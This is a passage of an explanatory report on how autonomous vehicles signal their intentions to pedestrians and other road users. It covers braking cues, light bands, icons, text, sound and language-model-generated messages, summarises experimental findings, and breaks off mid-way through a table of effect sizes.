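# How autonomous vehicles tell pedestrians and other road users what they will do: fixed signals and language-based interfaces

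## What a driverless vehicle must tell the people around it

An autonomous vehicle drives itself with no human ready to take over, at least within set areas and conditions. Suppose one approaches a pedestrian waiting to cross a city street where there are no markings or traffic lights. The car slows down, and the pedestrian looks for the driver but sees an empty seat. The car may be stopping for her, or it may be braking for traffic further along the street, and she has a few seconds to decide whether to step out.

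Such encounters are now common. Alphabet's Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Google's patent *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), filed in 2013, covers a self-driving car that uses a sign, lights or a loudspeaker to tell a pedestrian what it is doing or is about to do. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) collects 620 publications on the subject. Much of this work concerns pedestrians, but the vehicle must inform all road users, meaning anyone on or beside the road, including cyclists, riders and the drivers of ordinary cars.

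### What disappears with the driver

Human drivers communicate with pedestrians through signals as well as the car's movement. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) lists flashed lights, waves and eye contact among drivers' signals. Pedestrians look at the driver, raise a hand, smile, or shift slightly towards the road. In focus groups with fourteen people, reported in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025), four participants said they wait for a wave or a flash of the headlights where there is no marked crossing. One of them felt more confident crossing after a wave because it proved that driver and pedestrian had seen each other. The wave also settles who goes first. In *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) call the absence of this communication when there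 is no driver a "social interaction void".

The loss of a human driver's signals is easy to overstate, because drivers signal explicitly only in a minority of encounters and pedestrians often cannot see the driver at all. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments, each with 180 participants, using photographs of one car taken at six distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine kinds of light. In the first, participants said whether they could see if anyone was in the driver's seat; in the second, they said whether they could see where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers about gaze were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres 60% were. At 25 metres, 90% of the answers about the driver's presence were also "I can't see". Before the trials, 79% of the participants believed that pedestrians can make eye contact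 through a windshield, and afterwards 53% still did.

A car at 20 miles per hour covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which AlAdawy and colleagues put below the shortest gap that pedestrians accept. Most people must therefore decide whether to cross before they can see the driver. A still photograph cannot show a wave or a nod, however, and these can probably be seen from further away than a glance. The result also applies mainly to cars moving at ordinary city speeds. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which pedestrians relied on eye contact at low speeds and on the vehicle's behaviour at higher ones. The lack of a driver thus matters most where cars move slowly or stand still and the rules leave room for negotiation, as in car parks, narrow streets and unmarked crossings. In a car park, Habibovic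 and colleagues had 24 pedestrians meet a car that appeared to drive itself. The pedestrians reported feeling significantly less safe than with a conventional car, but the difference disappeared when the car had light signals.

### How the vehicle arrives at a decision

The driving software of an autonomous vehicle has something that resembles an intention. The software arrives at it in four steps, which the car in the opening example goes through as it nears the pedestrian.

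The vehicle first perceives its surroundings. Waymo (2024) lists its vehicles' sensors as lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and external audio receivers. The software uses their readings to build a picture of the scene, which here includes a person standing still at the kerb. Second, the software predicts what will happen. Waymo says its software works out the many possible paths that each road user may take: this person may stay where she is, or she may walk out. Third, the software plans an exact path and speed that will be safe given those predictions. Fourth, control software converts the plan into steering and braking. Developers may merge some of these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes one component that both predicts the behaviour of others and generates the vehicle's own trajectories.

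The output of the third step is the planned manoeuvre: what the planning software has decided to do over the next few seconds, such as stopping before a crossing. A research system from Tongji University in Shanghai gives an idea of its form. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, have their software score five options at an intersection. In their worked example, where an oncoming car is turning slowly across the vehicle's path, slowing down gets 0.48, accelerating 0.32, holding the speed 0.10, and each of the two turns 0.05. After the system has settled on an option, it computes a trajectory as two functions of time *t*, one for the distance *s* along the lane and one for the sideways offset *l* from the lane's reference line:

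*s*(*t*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*t* + *a*₂*t*² + *a*₃*t*³ + *a*₄*t*⁴

*l*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*t*² + *b*₃*t*³ + *b*₄*t*⁴ + *b*₅*t*⁵

The coefficients *a* and *b* determine where the car will be and how fast it will be going at each moment, which is all that is required to control the brakes and steering. They don't include the reason for braking or any message for people.

The plan can also change. A vehicle may run through the whole chain many times a second, and a small change in the scene can push an option that scored 0.32 above one that scored 0.48. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any option that differs from the previous choice to reduce switching back and forth, but the plan can still change. If it changes after the vehicle has announced a stop, the signal will no longer match what the vehicle does.

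### What road users want to know

Habibovic and colleagues listed pedestrians' needs based on earlier research, a field study, a survey and discussions with experts. Schwartz and Gronier sort the information a vehicle could give into awareness, intention, status and cooperation. A pedestrian at the kerb might express these needs as roughly the following questions.

- Is the vehicle driving itself? An autonomous vehicle may have a passenger in the driver's seat, whose nod or distracted look has no bearing on whether the car will brake. A pedestrian who knows this can stop looking to that person for an answer.
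- Has it seen me? A returned glance from the driver used to settle this.
- What will it do? Habibovic and colleagues ask for the vehicle's future state and not its current one, because anyone can watch a car slow down but nobody can watch its decision to stop.
- When will it do it? Someone halfway across the road has good reason to want a warning before a waiting car sets off.
- For whom is it doing it? Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, built an experiment around this question, with an automated car that slowed either for the pedestrian or for the traffic ahead of it.

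The last question concerns the addressee, the road user for whom a message is meant. A busy street may have several possible addressees, and they do not all need the same information. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put participants in three roles. The pedestrian wanted to cross in front of a car that was slowing down. The cyclist was riding straight on while automated cars turned right across the cycle path. The driver reached an intersection without signs where, under German rules, each of three cars had to wait for another, so none could lawfully go first. One of the drivers would normally break such a deadlock with a wave.

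### Movement, fixed signals and composed language

An autonomous vehicle can answer these questions through three channels. The first is movement, which every vehicle has and which needs no extra equipment. Road users infer a great deal from a vehicle's speed, braking, distance and position. These cues are least clear when a pedestrian most needs them because, as Colley and colleagues point out, a car that slows down may be yielding, approaching with caution or responding to uncertainty.

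The other two channels need an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is any device that lets a vehicle signal to people outside it. Most eHMIs use fixed signals, a small set that the designers choose in advance. Habibovic and colleagues, for example, mounted a strip of light at the top of the windshield. The middle part lights up when the car is driving itself. The light spreads outwards when the car is about to yield, pulses while the car waits, and shrinks back when the car is about to set off. Although the light moves, the signals are fixed because the strip can show only these four messages.

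A language-based interface displays or speaks messages composed for the scene, usually by a language model, instead of choosing them from a fixed list. In the Tongji system, the model receives the decision "straight-line deceleration" and produces the sentence "I am slowing down; please go ahead." It can also ask the other party questions, such as whether they intend to pass first. Adaptive signalling is a broader term for any system that chooses the content, timing, form or addressee of a signal based on the current scene, even if it only picks from a fixed set.

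The Tongji sentence combines two kinds of message that designers usually keep separate. "I am slowing down" describes the vehicle's status, which the literature calls an allocentric message. "Please go ahead" tells the road user what to do, which is called an egocentric message. Habibovic and colleagues advise against such instructions because another road user may endanger the pedestrian without the vehicle detecting it. The public does not necessarily share this caution. Participants in Schwartz and Gronier's study most liked the designs that project a green pedestrian crossing onto the road, which is close to an invitation to walk. Their preference does not answer the objection, because a vehicle controls its own braking but not a motorcycle in the next lane. An invitation to walk may also encourage over-trust, which means relying on a signal more than its reliability warrants, for example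 by crossing without checking the traffic.

### Language models in and around the vehicle

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text in response to text. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can describe a street scene from a camera picture. *X-Blocks* (2026) identifies two main uses of these models in research on automated vehicles: describing and explaining what a car is doing from video, and adding language understanding to the driving system itself.

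Waymo currently uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to help its vehicles handle rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the model can prompt the driving software to turn around or take another route. This output goes only to the driving software, not to people on the pavement. Waymo (2026) also reported that such models reason well, but that they respond too slowly to steer a vehicle from moment to moment and have too weak a sense of space to drive alone, so faster components handle the immediate driving.

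The speed of messages to pedestrians also matters. Latency is the time between an event and when the message about it appears, and a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers more than eight metres during each second of latency.

### How researchers test these signals

Testing a new signal on people in front of a moving car is dangerous, so most experiments simulate either the street or the automation. In a virtual-reality study, participants usually wear a headset and walk through a simulated street. Colley and colleagues gave their 40 participants a floor area of about seven by two metres to walk in as pedestrians, a steering wheel and pedals to use as drivers, and a real bicycle on a stand, with a fan for the headwind, to ride as cyclists. Other laboratories project the street onto the walls of a room. Online studies with videos or photographs are cheaper and reach more people, but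 participants only watch and answer questions. All of these methods let researchers repeat a scene exactly and stage failures that would be unacceptable on a road. However, participants may well be bolder than they would be in real traffic, because a wrong decision puts them in no danger.

In a hidden-driver study, also called a Wizard of Oz study, a concealed person drives a real car on a real street. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), an experimenter wore a car-seat costume that covered the head and upper body, and drove with both hands low on the steering wheel. Cyclists rode the same route four times in each of two sessions and met the car once per ride, twice with a visible driver and twice without. Other teams have put a dummy steering wheel in front of a passenger while the real driver steers from the other side.

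AlAdawy and colleagues contrast two hidden-driver studies that seem to disagree. In one, most pedestrians decided whether to cross in front of an apparently driverless car from the vehicle's cues alone. In the other, many said they would not cross in front of such a car. Both results may be true, because the first concerns what people did and the second what they expected to do.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that participants in studies with a costumed driver never encounter the behaviour of a real automated vehicle, because a person is doing the braking. The choice of method also seems to affect how useful an interface appears. Tran and colleagues note that virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits from external interfaces, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver studies give more mixed results. The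 evidence for a benefit is therefore weaker when it comes only from virtual reality than when researchers have also found the benefit on a street.

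## What a vehicle's movement reveals and when it misleads

Most people who cross in front of a car go by its movement. The pedestrian in the opening example first has to judge how soon the car will reach her, which she can do without knowing its distance or speed. As the car approaches, its image in her eye grows. The size of the image divided by the rate at which it grows is roughly the car's distance divided by its speed, which is the time left until it arrives. Pedestrians can get this wrong, and *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) cites several studies in which they over- or underestimated a vehicle's speed or the time available to cross. The judgement also assumes that the car will keep its speed, and she doesn't yet know whether it will.

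### What the first seconds of braking show

A car at 30 km/h covers 8.33 metres per second, so from 30 metres away it arrives in 3.6 seconds. To stop over a distance *d* from a speed *v*, it needs a constant braking *a* of

*a* = *v*² / 2*d* = 8.33² / (2 × 30) ≈ 1.16 m/s²

This braking is gentle. After one second the car has lost about 14% of its speed and is still doing nearly 26 km/h. It is 22.2 metres from the pedestrian, and a car that had not braked would be 21.7 metres away. She has to notice that difference of about 60 centimetres head-on, where she cannot see the brake lights. If she waits until the car has stopped, she waits 7.2 seconds, twice as long as the car would have taken to reach her at its original speed.

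Even if the pedestrian reads the car's speed perfectly, she may not be able to tell what it will do next. Suppose she is waiting to cross a side street just round a corner, and the car slows from 30 to 15 km/h over 22.5 metres before turning into that street. Her crossing is 7.5 metres further on. The car decelerates at (8.33² − 4.17²) / (2 × 22.5) = 1.16 m/s², the same rate as a car stopping for her. For the first 3.6 seconds, the two cars have the same speed and are equally far from her. The stopping car then takes another 3.6 seconds to come to a halt, while the turning car reaches her in 1.8. A turn indicator would distinguish these two cars, but no standard signal shows whether a car is slowing for her or for a van parked further along.

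### How rarely drivers and pedestrians signal

Pedestrians deal with this uncertainty every day, mostly without signals from drivers. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) sent observers to six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where people cross without traffic lights. One observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the approaching driver. They recorded 701 interactions in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. No driver used the horn, and two flashed their headlights. Drivers made hand gestures in 19 (4%) of the 475 interactions for which the observers recorded the driver's hands. About 6% of the pedestrians gestured, but 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

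The team also questioned 144 pedestrians straight after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, but 27% reported that the driver had returned their gaze. The observers could not check this because they had dropped eye contact from their list after a pilot study showed they could not identify it with certainty. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (Dey and Terken, 2017), a video study of busy traffic, similarly concluded that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that the vehicle's motion mattered more.

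These figures come from places where signalling is least likely. The speed limit at all six sites was about 50 km/h, and Lee, Madigan and colleagues expect more signalling on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks. De Winter and Dodou describe a car-park study by Uttley and colleagues that supports this expectation. Pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers usually either stopped or drove on when pedestrians looked at them, and were more likely to slow down without stopping when pedestrians did not.

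### Crossing in front of an empty seat

Hidden-driver studies test how people respond to a car when they can't see a driver. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised the driver of a Volkswagen as a car seat, fitted the car with dummy sensors and put "Stanford Autonomous Car" on its doors. They tested it at two places on the Stanford campus, a car-park exit where pedestrians had the right of way and a traffic circle busy with cyclists. The team filmed 67 people and interviewed 30 of them. Of those interviewed, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought that the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone still crossed normally.

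On the first day the hidden driver drove conservatively, and the apparent lack of a driver caused little trouble. On the second day he approached faster, stopped later, and briefly set off again after a full stop, just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The car's movement no longer made sense to people, who hesitated, slowed down or stopped, and searched repeatedly for a driver. Two of them walked around the car.

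*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test in everyday traffic. The car surprised some pedestrians and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it without any added signal. The paper concludes that the car's motion may be enough in routine encounters. That conclusion doesn't cover unusual encounters, and results like these may also depend on who the pedestrians are. Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that a campus in Silicon Valley has more than its share of pedestrians who are curious about automation.

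Other field studies found people who still wanted a response. In *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), some pedestrians gestured to a car with no visible driver, apparently to thank it or to show that they meant to cross. According to swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles*, the Swiss research institute Empa spent two days filming pedestrians' reactions to a driverless vehicle near a large supermarket. Older pedestrians looked for eye contact with someone in charge and were more afraid of the technology, while younger ones were more confident or barely impressed.

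### When the braking itself is ambiguous

Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, measured how people's willingness to cross changed as a car approached, which a record of whether they crossed would not show. They showed 23 people, aged 22 to 29, videos of a car that was travelling at 50 km/h when it was 50 metres away and then stopped where they were standing. The participants swiped up or down on a tablet as they became more or less willing to cross. The car braked in one of three ways: gently throughout, late and hard, or gently at first and then hard at the end, with a stretch at fairly high speed in between. Each participant saw every braking style with and without a display on the front of the car that lit up with "Please cross" in Chinese.

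Without the display, people were most willing to cross when the car braked gently. The display made them more willing with all three styles and lowered their ratings of anxiety and risk. Willingness rose least with gentle braking and most with the mixed style, though only slightly more than with hard braking. In interviews, participants said the mixed style first suggested that the car was yielding, but its speed then made them doubt it. With hard braking, the display took effect later, from about two seconds before the stop instead of three, possibly because text is harder to read on a faster car.

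The experiment supports the limited claim that an external interface helps most when the car's movement is hard to interpret. The car stopped in every video, so participants were always right to be more willing to cross. The message was also an instruction, so some participants may have followed it without understanding the car any better.

### Why autonomous vehicles are harder to read

Autonomous vehicles may cause this kind of doubt more often than human drivers do, partly because they brake more smoothly. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) analysed recordings from overhead cameras at four junctions with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. The 28 automated vehicles in the data, all turning left, generally began to slow earlier than human drivers and spread their braking along the turn. Human drivers braked harder, often close to the crossing.

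The researchers then searched for pedestrians who were walking, slowed down, and sped up again while a left-turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 such hesitations, 14 near human-driven cars and nine near automated ones. In several of the nine, the pedestrian began to slow as the automated vehicle entered the junction and kept slowing although the vehicle made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suggest that these pedestrians saw no deceleration and took this to mean that the car would not yield. Nine cases cannot prove this, but it is consistent with how little braking changes a car's position at first. Braking at 1.16 m/s² makes a difference of only 60 centimetres in the first second, and a gentler start, though more comfortable for the passenger, is even harder for a pedestrian to see.

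A car that has already stopped can also be confusing. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen call this the "halting problem". The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes their study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows down and the parents wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that researchers have seen the same problem with robots in public spaces, where people cannot tell whether a halted machine is giving way to someone. Enthusiasts filmed and uploaded the car videos, so the clips show that such scenes occur but not how often.

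Replanning can produce this stop-and-start movement. For example, a pedestrian waits at the kerb to see whether a stopped car will stay stopped. The software predicts that she will remain there, so it plans to drive on. The car starts rolling just as she steps out, so the software changes its prediction and the car brakes again. She steps back, and the sequence can repeat. A human driver would probably end it by staying stopped long enough to show her that she can cross.

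Autonomous vehicles also brake out of caution towards other cars. In interviews reported in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a passenger from Wuhan, China, complained that the robotaxi (driverless taxi) brakes hard whenever other cars change lanes or overtake. A pedestrian at the kerb who sees the car brake could easily think it is stopping for her.

### Stand-offs between robotaxis

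In October 2026, three robotaxis from different companies blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with cars parked along both sides. A Waymo and a Zoox met from opposite directions, and a Tesla Cybercab was also involved. According to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to back up to make room. The Cybercab moved back and forth several times without ending the deadlock.

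The Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *서로 다른 무인택시 3대…도로 위 '눈치싸움?'*, mentions two earlier stand-offs: three Waymos blocked each other in San Francisco in December 2025, and a Waymo and a Zoox stopped face to face at a junction in May 2026. The San Francisco case shows that even vehicles from the same manufacturer can block each other. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that developers trained these vehicles to deal with erratic human drivers, and that the vehicles now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

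Traffic law often doesn't settle who has priority in such encounters. When obstacles narrow a road from both sides, for example, no rule explicitly determines who goes first, so the drivers have to negotiate, as *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* explains. They do much of this through how they move their vehicles. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, describes how road users can combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency or make requests. Backing up, for instance, offers the other driver the chance to go first. When the Cybercab reversed in Austin, however, neither of the other vehicles went through, at least not before it rolled forward again.

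The three vehicles each relied on their own sensors and had no link to one another. They needed a way to set the order in which they would move, whether by radio, by a common rule or by movements that all of them could interpret. A better display for pedestrians would not have cleared the street. The video cannot show whether each driving system failed to recognise a gap or recognised it but planned to wait.

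Reports of robotaxi trouble often fail to distinguish between three kinds of failure. In a failure to show intent, the vehicle has a sensible plan, but people outside can't tell what it is. In a failure of perception, the vehicle misses or misinterprets something in the scene. In a failure of decision, it chooses a bad manoeuvre. An external interface directly addresses only the failure to show intent. Announcing a bad manoeuvre doesn't correct it, but may give people time to get out of the way.

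One encounter can contain more than one of these. *Driving While Human* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2026) describes a Waymo that had stopped in a residential street with the writer's car waiting behind it. Nobody was getting in or out, and its roof light gave no sign of a stop. At that point, a clear status message could have helped. The Waymo then reversed towards the writer's car, stopped after a blast of the horn, and reversed again, so the writer had to back away twice to avoid a collision. The software had either not detected the car behind or had made a poor choice, and a message would not have adequately fixed either problem.

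In a second, simpler incident in Austin, a Waymo made a driving error. According to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), it turned right into the wrong lane, which left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. Meanwhile, the Cybercab's display kept showing "Arriving soon".

### Making the movement easier to read

If people look mainly at a car's movement, engineers can shape that movement to show the car's plan sooner. The simplest way is to brake more firmly at the start. In the worked example, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² for the first second loses 24% of its speed in that second instead of 14%. It then needs less than 0.9 m/s² for the rest of the way, but takes about one second longer to stop. Tian and colleagues found that early, gentle braking made people more willing to cross than late, hard braking, and they cite earlier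 work that found the same preference, in which crossings also took longer. Their mixed style suggests that early braking helps only if the car keeps slowing, because a car that eases off the brake seems to be no longer yielding.

Stopping further back also helps. If the car in the example stops five metres short of the pedestrian, it must brake at 1.39 m/s², which is only slightly easier to see in the first second. But it stops after 6.0 seconds instead of 7.2, and the gap in front of it suggests that it is leaving room for someone. Human drivers do this when they stop before the line, and de Winter and Dodou list it as a human habit that autonomous vehicles could copy. These gains are calculated, and it would take an experiment to show how much pedestrians respond to them.

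Movements with an invented meaning have worked less well. De Winter and Dodou describe a study by Sripada and colleagues in which 1,104 people watched animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made participants expect a stop only slightly more than driving straight did. Few seemed to understand the shift as a signal. Many thought that the car was avoiding them, or that a driver or a faulty part had made it swerve.

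Pedestrians may not understand an autonomous vehicle that copies human drivers. A driver who creeps forward is usually asking to go first, but in a study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, pedestrians could not always tell whether a vehicle was creeping because of a human mistake or because it was programmed to. In the same study, people liked a car that kept to the middle of its lane at least as much as one that replayed a human's driving. An autonomous vehicle therefore doesn't have to imitate a person, but people may have to learn what its movements mean, as they would with a new light.

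### Whether vehicles need external interfaces at all

The review by Tran and colleagues found that researchers broadly agree that an external interface should use simple visual cues, but still disagree about whether vehicles need one in addition to their movement. De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external interfaces and five in favour.

Opponents argue that interfaces are unnecessary because evidence shows that pedestrians rely on vehicle movement and rarely receive signals from drivers. They also object that designers cannot agree on what to show. By 2019, researchers and companies had proposed 70 concepts, and specialists still disagreed about colours and whether to use text. An interface can also distract or confuse people, or lead them to trust the vehicle too much. It may also go unnoticed. In one test in busy city traffic, pedestrians often did not see the light strip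 on the car, and in another they looked at the car no more often when it had an interface.

The rarity of signals is weaker evidence than it seems, because drivers have few ways to signal beyond lamps, a horn and their hands, and cannot easily show that they mean to keep or reduce their speed. Rare cases also add up in a large fleet. Waymo provides roughly 357,000 driverless rides in California every week. If each ride involved one encounter with a pedestrian, 4% of those encounters would be about 14,000 a week.

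Relying on movement does not always keep people safe either. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections that involved 20 pedestrians and 36 cyclists. In 36 of the crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. An earlier signal might have prevented some of these crashes, but so might a vehicle that reliably detects people and brakes, even without an interface. Supporters of interfaces add that they can show things movement cannot, such as whether the car is driving itself, and that people want them. In a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, 23 of 28 participants ranked a car without an interface last among five options. Opinions were more divided on the road, where 14 of 30 pedestrians who met an automated shuttle said its signals had not made it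 easier to understand or predict.

Research on eye contact helps explain why there is evidence for both sides. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, nobody wanted to cross in front of a car that was setting off, wherever its driver was looking. But when the car was slowing down or waiting, eye contact made people considerably more willing to cross. An added signal probably matters in the same short phase, when the car is no longer an obvious threat but has not clearly yielded.

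Supporters also argue that an interface can announce a decision before the car begins to carry it out, which no movement cue can do. This argument does not depend on replacing the driver. In an experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, the car always began to brake 35 metres from the pedestrian, and participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The interface announced the stop at 50, 35 or 20 metres. It made people feel safe sooner in each case, but the gain was largest at 50 metres, before the braking had begun. Earlier or firmer braking could provide part of that advantage, but the car would lose some time.

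## Fixed signals: lights, icons and set phrases

An external interface can signal a stop before the car starts to brake only if the planning software triggers the signal. For fixed signals, this takes a short list of rules that assigns a signal to each planned manoeuvre.

### From the planned manoeuvre to the light

Suppose the car in the opening example has a light band, a strip of LEDs across its front. While the car drives itself, the band glows steadily. When the car detects the pedestrian, its planning software selects a response. Google's patent lists stopping, slowing down and yielding as possible responses. If the software selects stopping, a rule triggers the signal for yielding, and the band pulses while the car brakes and waits. After the pedestrian has crossed, the software selects driving on, and another rule replaces the pulsing with a signal that the car is about to move.

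| State | What the band shows | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steady light | The automated system takes control | The planner commits to yielding, or a person takes over |
| Yielding | Slow pulsing of the whole band | The planner has chosen to stop for a road user and has kept to that choice for a set time | The path is clear and the planner chooses to go |
| About to start | Light shrinking towards the middle | The planner has chosen to go, but the car is still standing | A set delay passes and the car moves off, or someone steps out and the car goes back to yielding |

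Lau, Nguyen and colleagues tested the table's steady and pulsing lights at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for *From Visions to Reality* (2024). The shrinking light comes from the windshield strip of Habibovic and colleagues. Many light bands have no signal to show that the car is setting off, so a pedestrian halfway across sees only that the pulsing has stopped, perhaps just as the car begins to roll.

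The rule that starts the pulsing is the difficult one, because the car's plans change. Suppose the planner makes a new plan ten times a second, and the pulsing starts only after five plans in a row include the stop. That takes half a second, in which a car at 30 km/h covers about four metres. A shorter wait gives the pedestrian earlier notice but makes the car more likely to signal a stop and then cancel it.

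Experiments often avoid this problem. On DLR's test track, a roadside sensor measured the car's distance, and a computer used radio to switch the band to pulsing when the car was 27.5 metres away. A hidden person did the braking, so no plan could change. *Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs* (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup closer to a working system, an automated Jeep in which one unit controlled both the speed and the light, and switched the light on when it detected a pedestrian in a marked area.

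### What each form can express

Light bands can show only a few states because people have to tell them apart by colour and pattern alone, but the bands need no shared language and can run around the whole vehicle. The European research project interACT, which developed the bands on the Jeep, also tried icons on a display and projections on the road. It found light the most promising, partly because vehicles already communicate with lights.

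Icons can use symbols that people already know, such as the walking figure on a pedestrian light. But it can be unclear whether an icon refers to the car or the pedestrian. A raised hand on a car's display could mean that the car is stopping or that the pedestrian should stop.

Some designers use animated eyes to show that the car has detected someone. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) describes a typical rule, in which the eyes look towards the pedestrian when the car is stopping and away when it is driving on. Because the rule depends on whether the car is stopping, the eyes look away from a pedestrian it has detected but won't stop for, even though she might have good reason to want to know that it has detected her.

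Set text is more exact. Pedestrians can understand "Stopping" without learning a code, but they have to know the language and be close enough to read it. Designers can use text to report the car's status or to give an instruction, such as the "Please cross" display that Tian and colleagues tested. A projection can also show a location by marking a line on the road where the car will stop or drawing a crossing in front of the car, though sunlight can wash the image out.

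Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere or cannot see. A tone, like a light, has one or two meanings that people must learn, while a recorded phrase can be as exact as text. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech to other forms. But everyone within earshot hears the phrase, including people the car is not stopping for.

All these forms limit the vehicle to messages its designers foresaw. A car slowing for a parked van, for example, can signal that reason only if its designers included a message for it.

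### Why cyan and slow pulsing became common

Red, amber and green already have meanings in traffic, and red and green are ambiguous on a moving vehicle. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, a green strip means the pedestrian should cross and a red one means they should wait. But people also know red from brake lights, which show that a car is slowing down, and they could take green to mean that the car itself is about to go. Blue-green (cyan or turquoise) has almost no established meaning on the road, so designers can assign it one.

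Because cyan has no established meaning, people find it less striking than the colours they know. Some participants in Colley and colleagues' experiment asked for amber or red, which they thought would stand out better on a white car. The paper advises against both because drivers already use them to signal turning and stopping. Cyan may also work less well for people with red-green colour blindness. Lau and colleagues excluded people with this condition to make sure every participant could perceive the colour, so their results do not show how well the band works for this group.

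Designers use pulsing because the steady light already shows that the car is driving itself. The pulse also has to look different from a turn indicator, which switches on and off between one and two times a second. The DLR band pulsed more slowly, at 0.66 times a second, and the Jeep's slow pulse ran at 0.4 times a second, fading smoothly between full brightness and 2%. The whole band pulses at once because a pattern that sweeps to one side could look like an arrow. According to *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026), earlier studies found that a uniformly pulsing cyan band on the front of the vehicle effectively suggests that it is giving way.

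A slower pulse also takes longer to recognise. One full pulse lasts 1.5 seconds at 0.66 hertz and 2.5 seconds at 0.4 hertz, and a car at a steady 30 km/h covers about 13 and 21 metres in those times. A pedestrian needs to watch only enough of the cycle to tell a fading light from a steady one.

A pedestrian must already have learned what a pulsing blue-green light means, since nothing about it suggests that a car is stopping. Lau and colleagues describe a BMW simulator study in which different light signals made no difference to when people started to cross, but people started earlier when the signals had been explained to them. They also cite a study in which people understood a light band correctly after at most three encounters. Such a signal is quick to learn, provided that every manufacturer uses the same one. A participant in Colley and colleagues' study said that different signals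 would be "too confusing and too hard to learn".

Designers could reuse a familiar signal instead. Lee and colleagues tested flashing headlights for this reason, alongside a slow-pulsing band. But a familiar signal can still be ambiguous, because drivers flash their headlights both to let someone go and to warn them to stay back.

### One band for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

If people have to learn a signal, it helps if the same one works whether they are walking, cycling or driving. In *eHMI for All*, Colley and colleagues tested a slow-pulsing cyan band on all four sides of automated cars. Each of the 40 participants took all three roles in virtual reality, with and without the band. The scenes had three levels of distraction: nobody else nearby, bystanders at the roadside, or someone crossing the participant's path. Each person experienced 18 scenes of 20 to 30 seconds.

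The band improved every rating of the encounter:

| Rating (scale) | Without band | With band | Partial eta squared | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Understandability (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
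| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | −0.04 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The last two columns give the size of each effect, ignoring its direction. Partial eta squared compares the variation that the band explains with the variation left over:

η²ₚ = variation due to the band / (variation due to the band + leftover variation)

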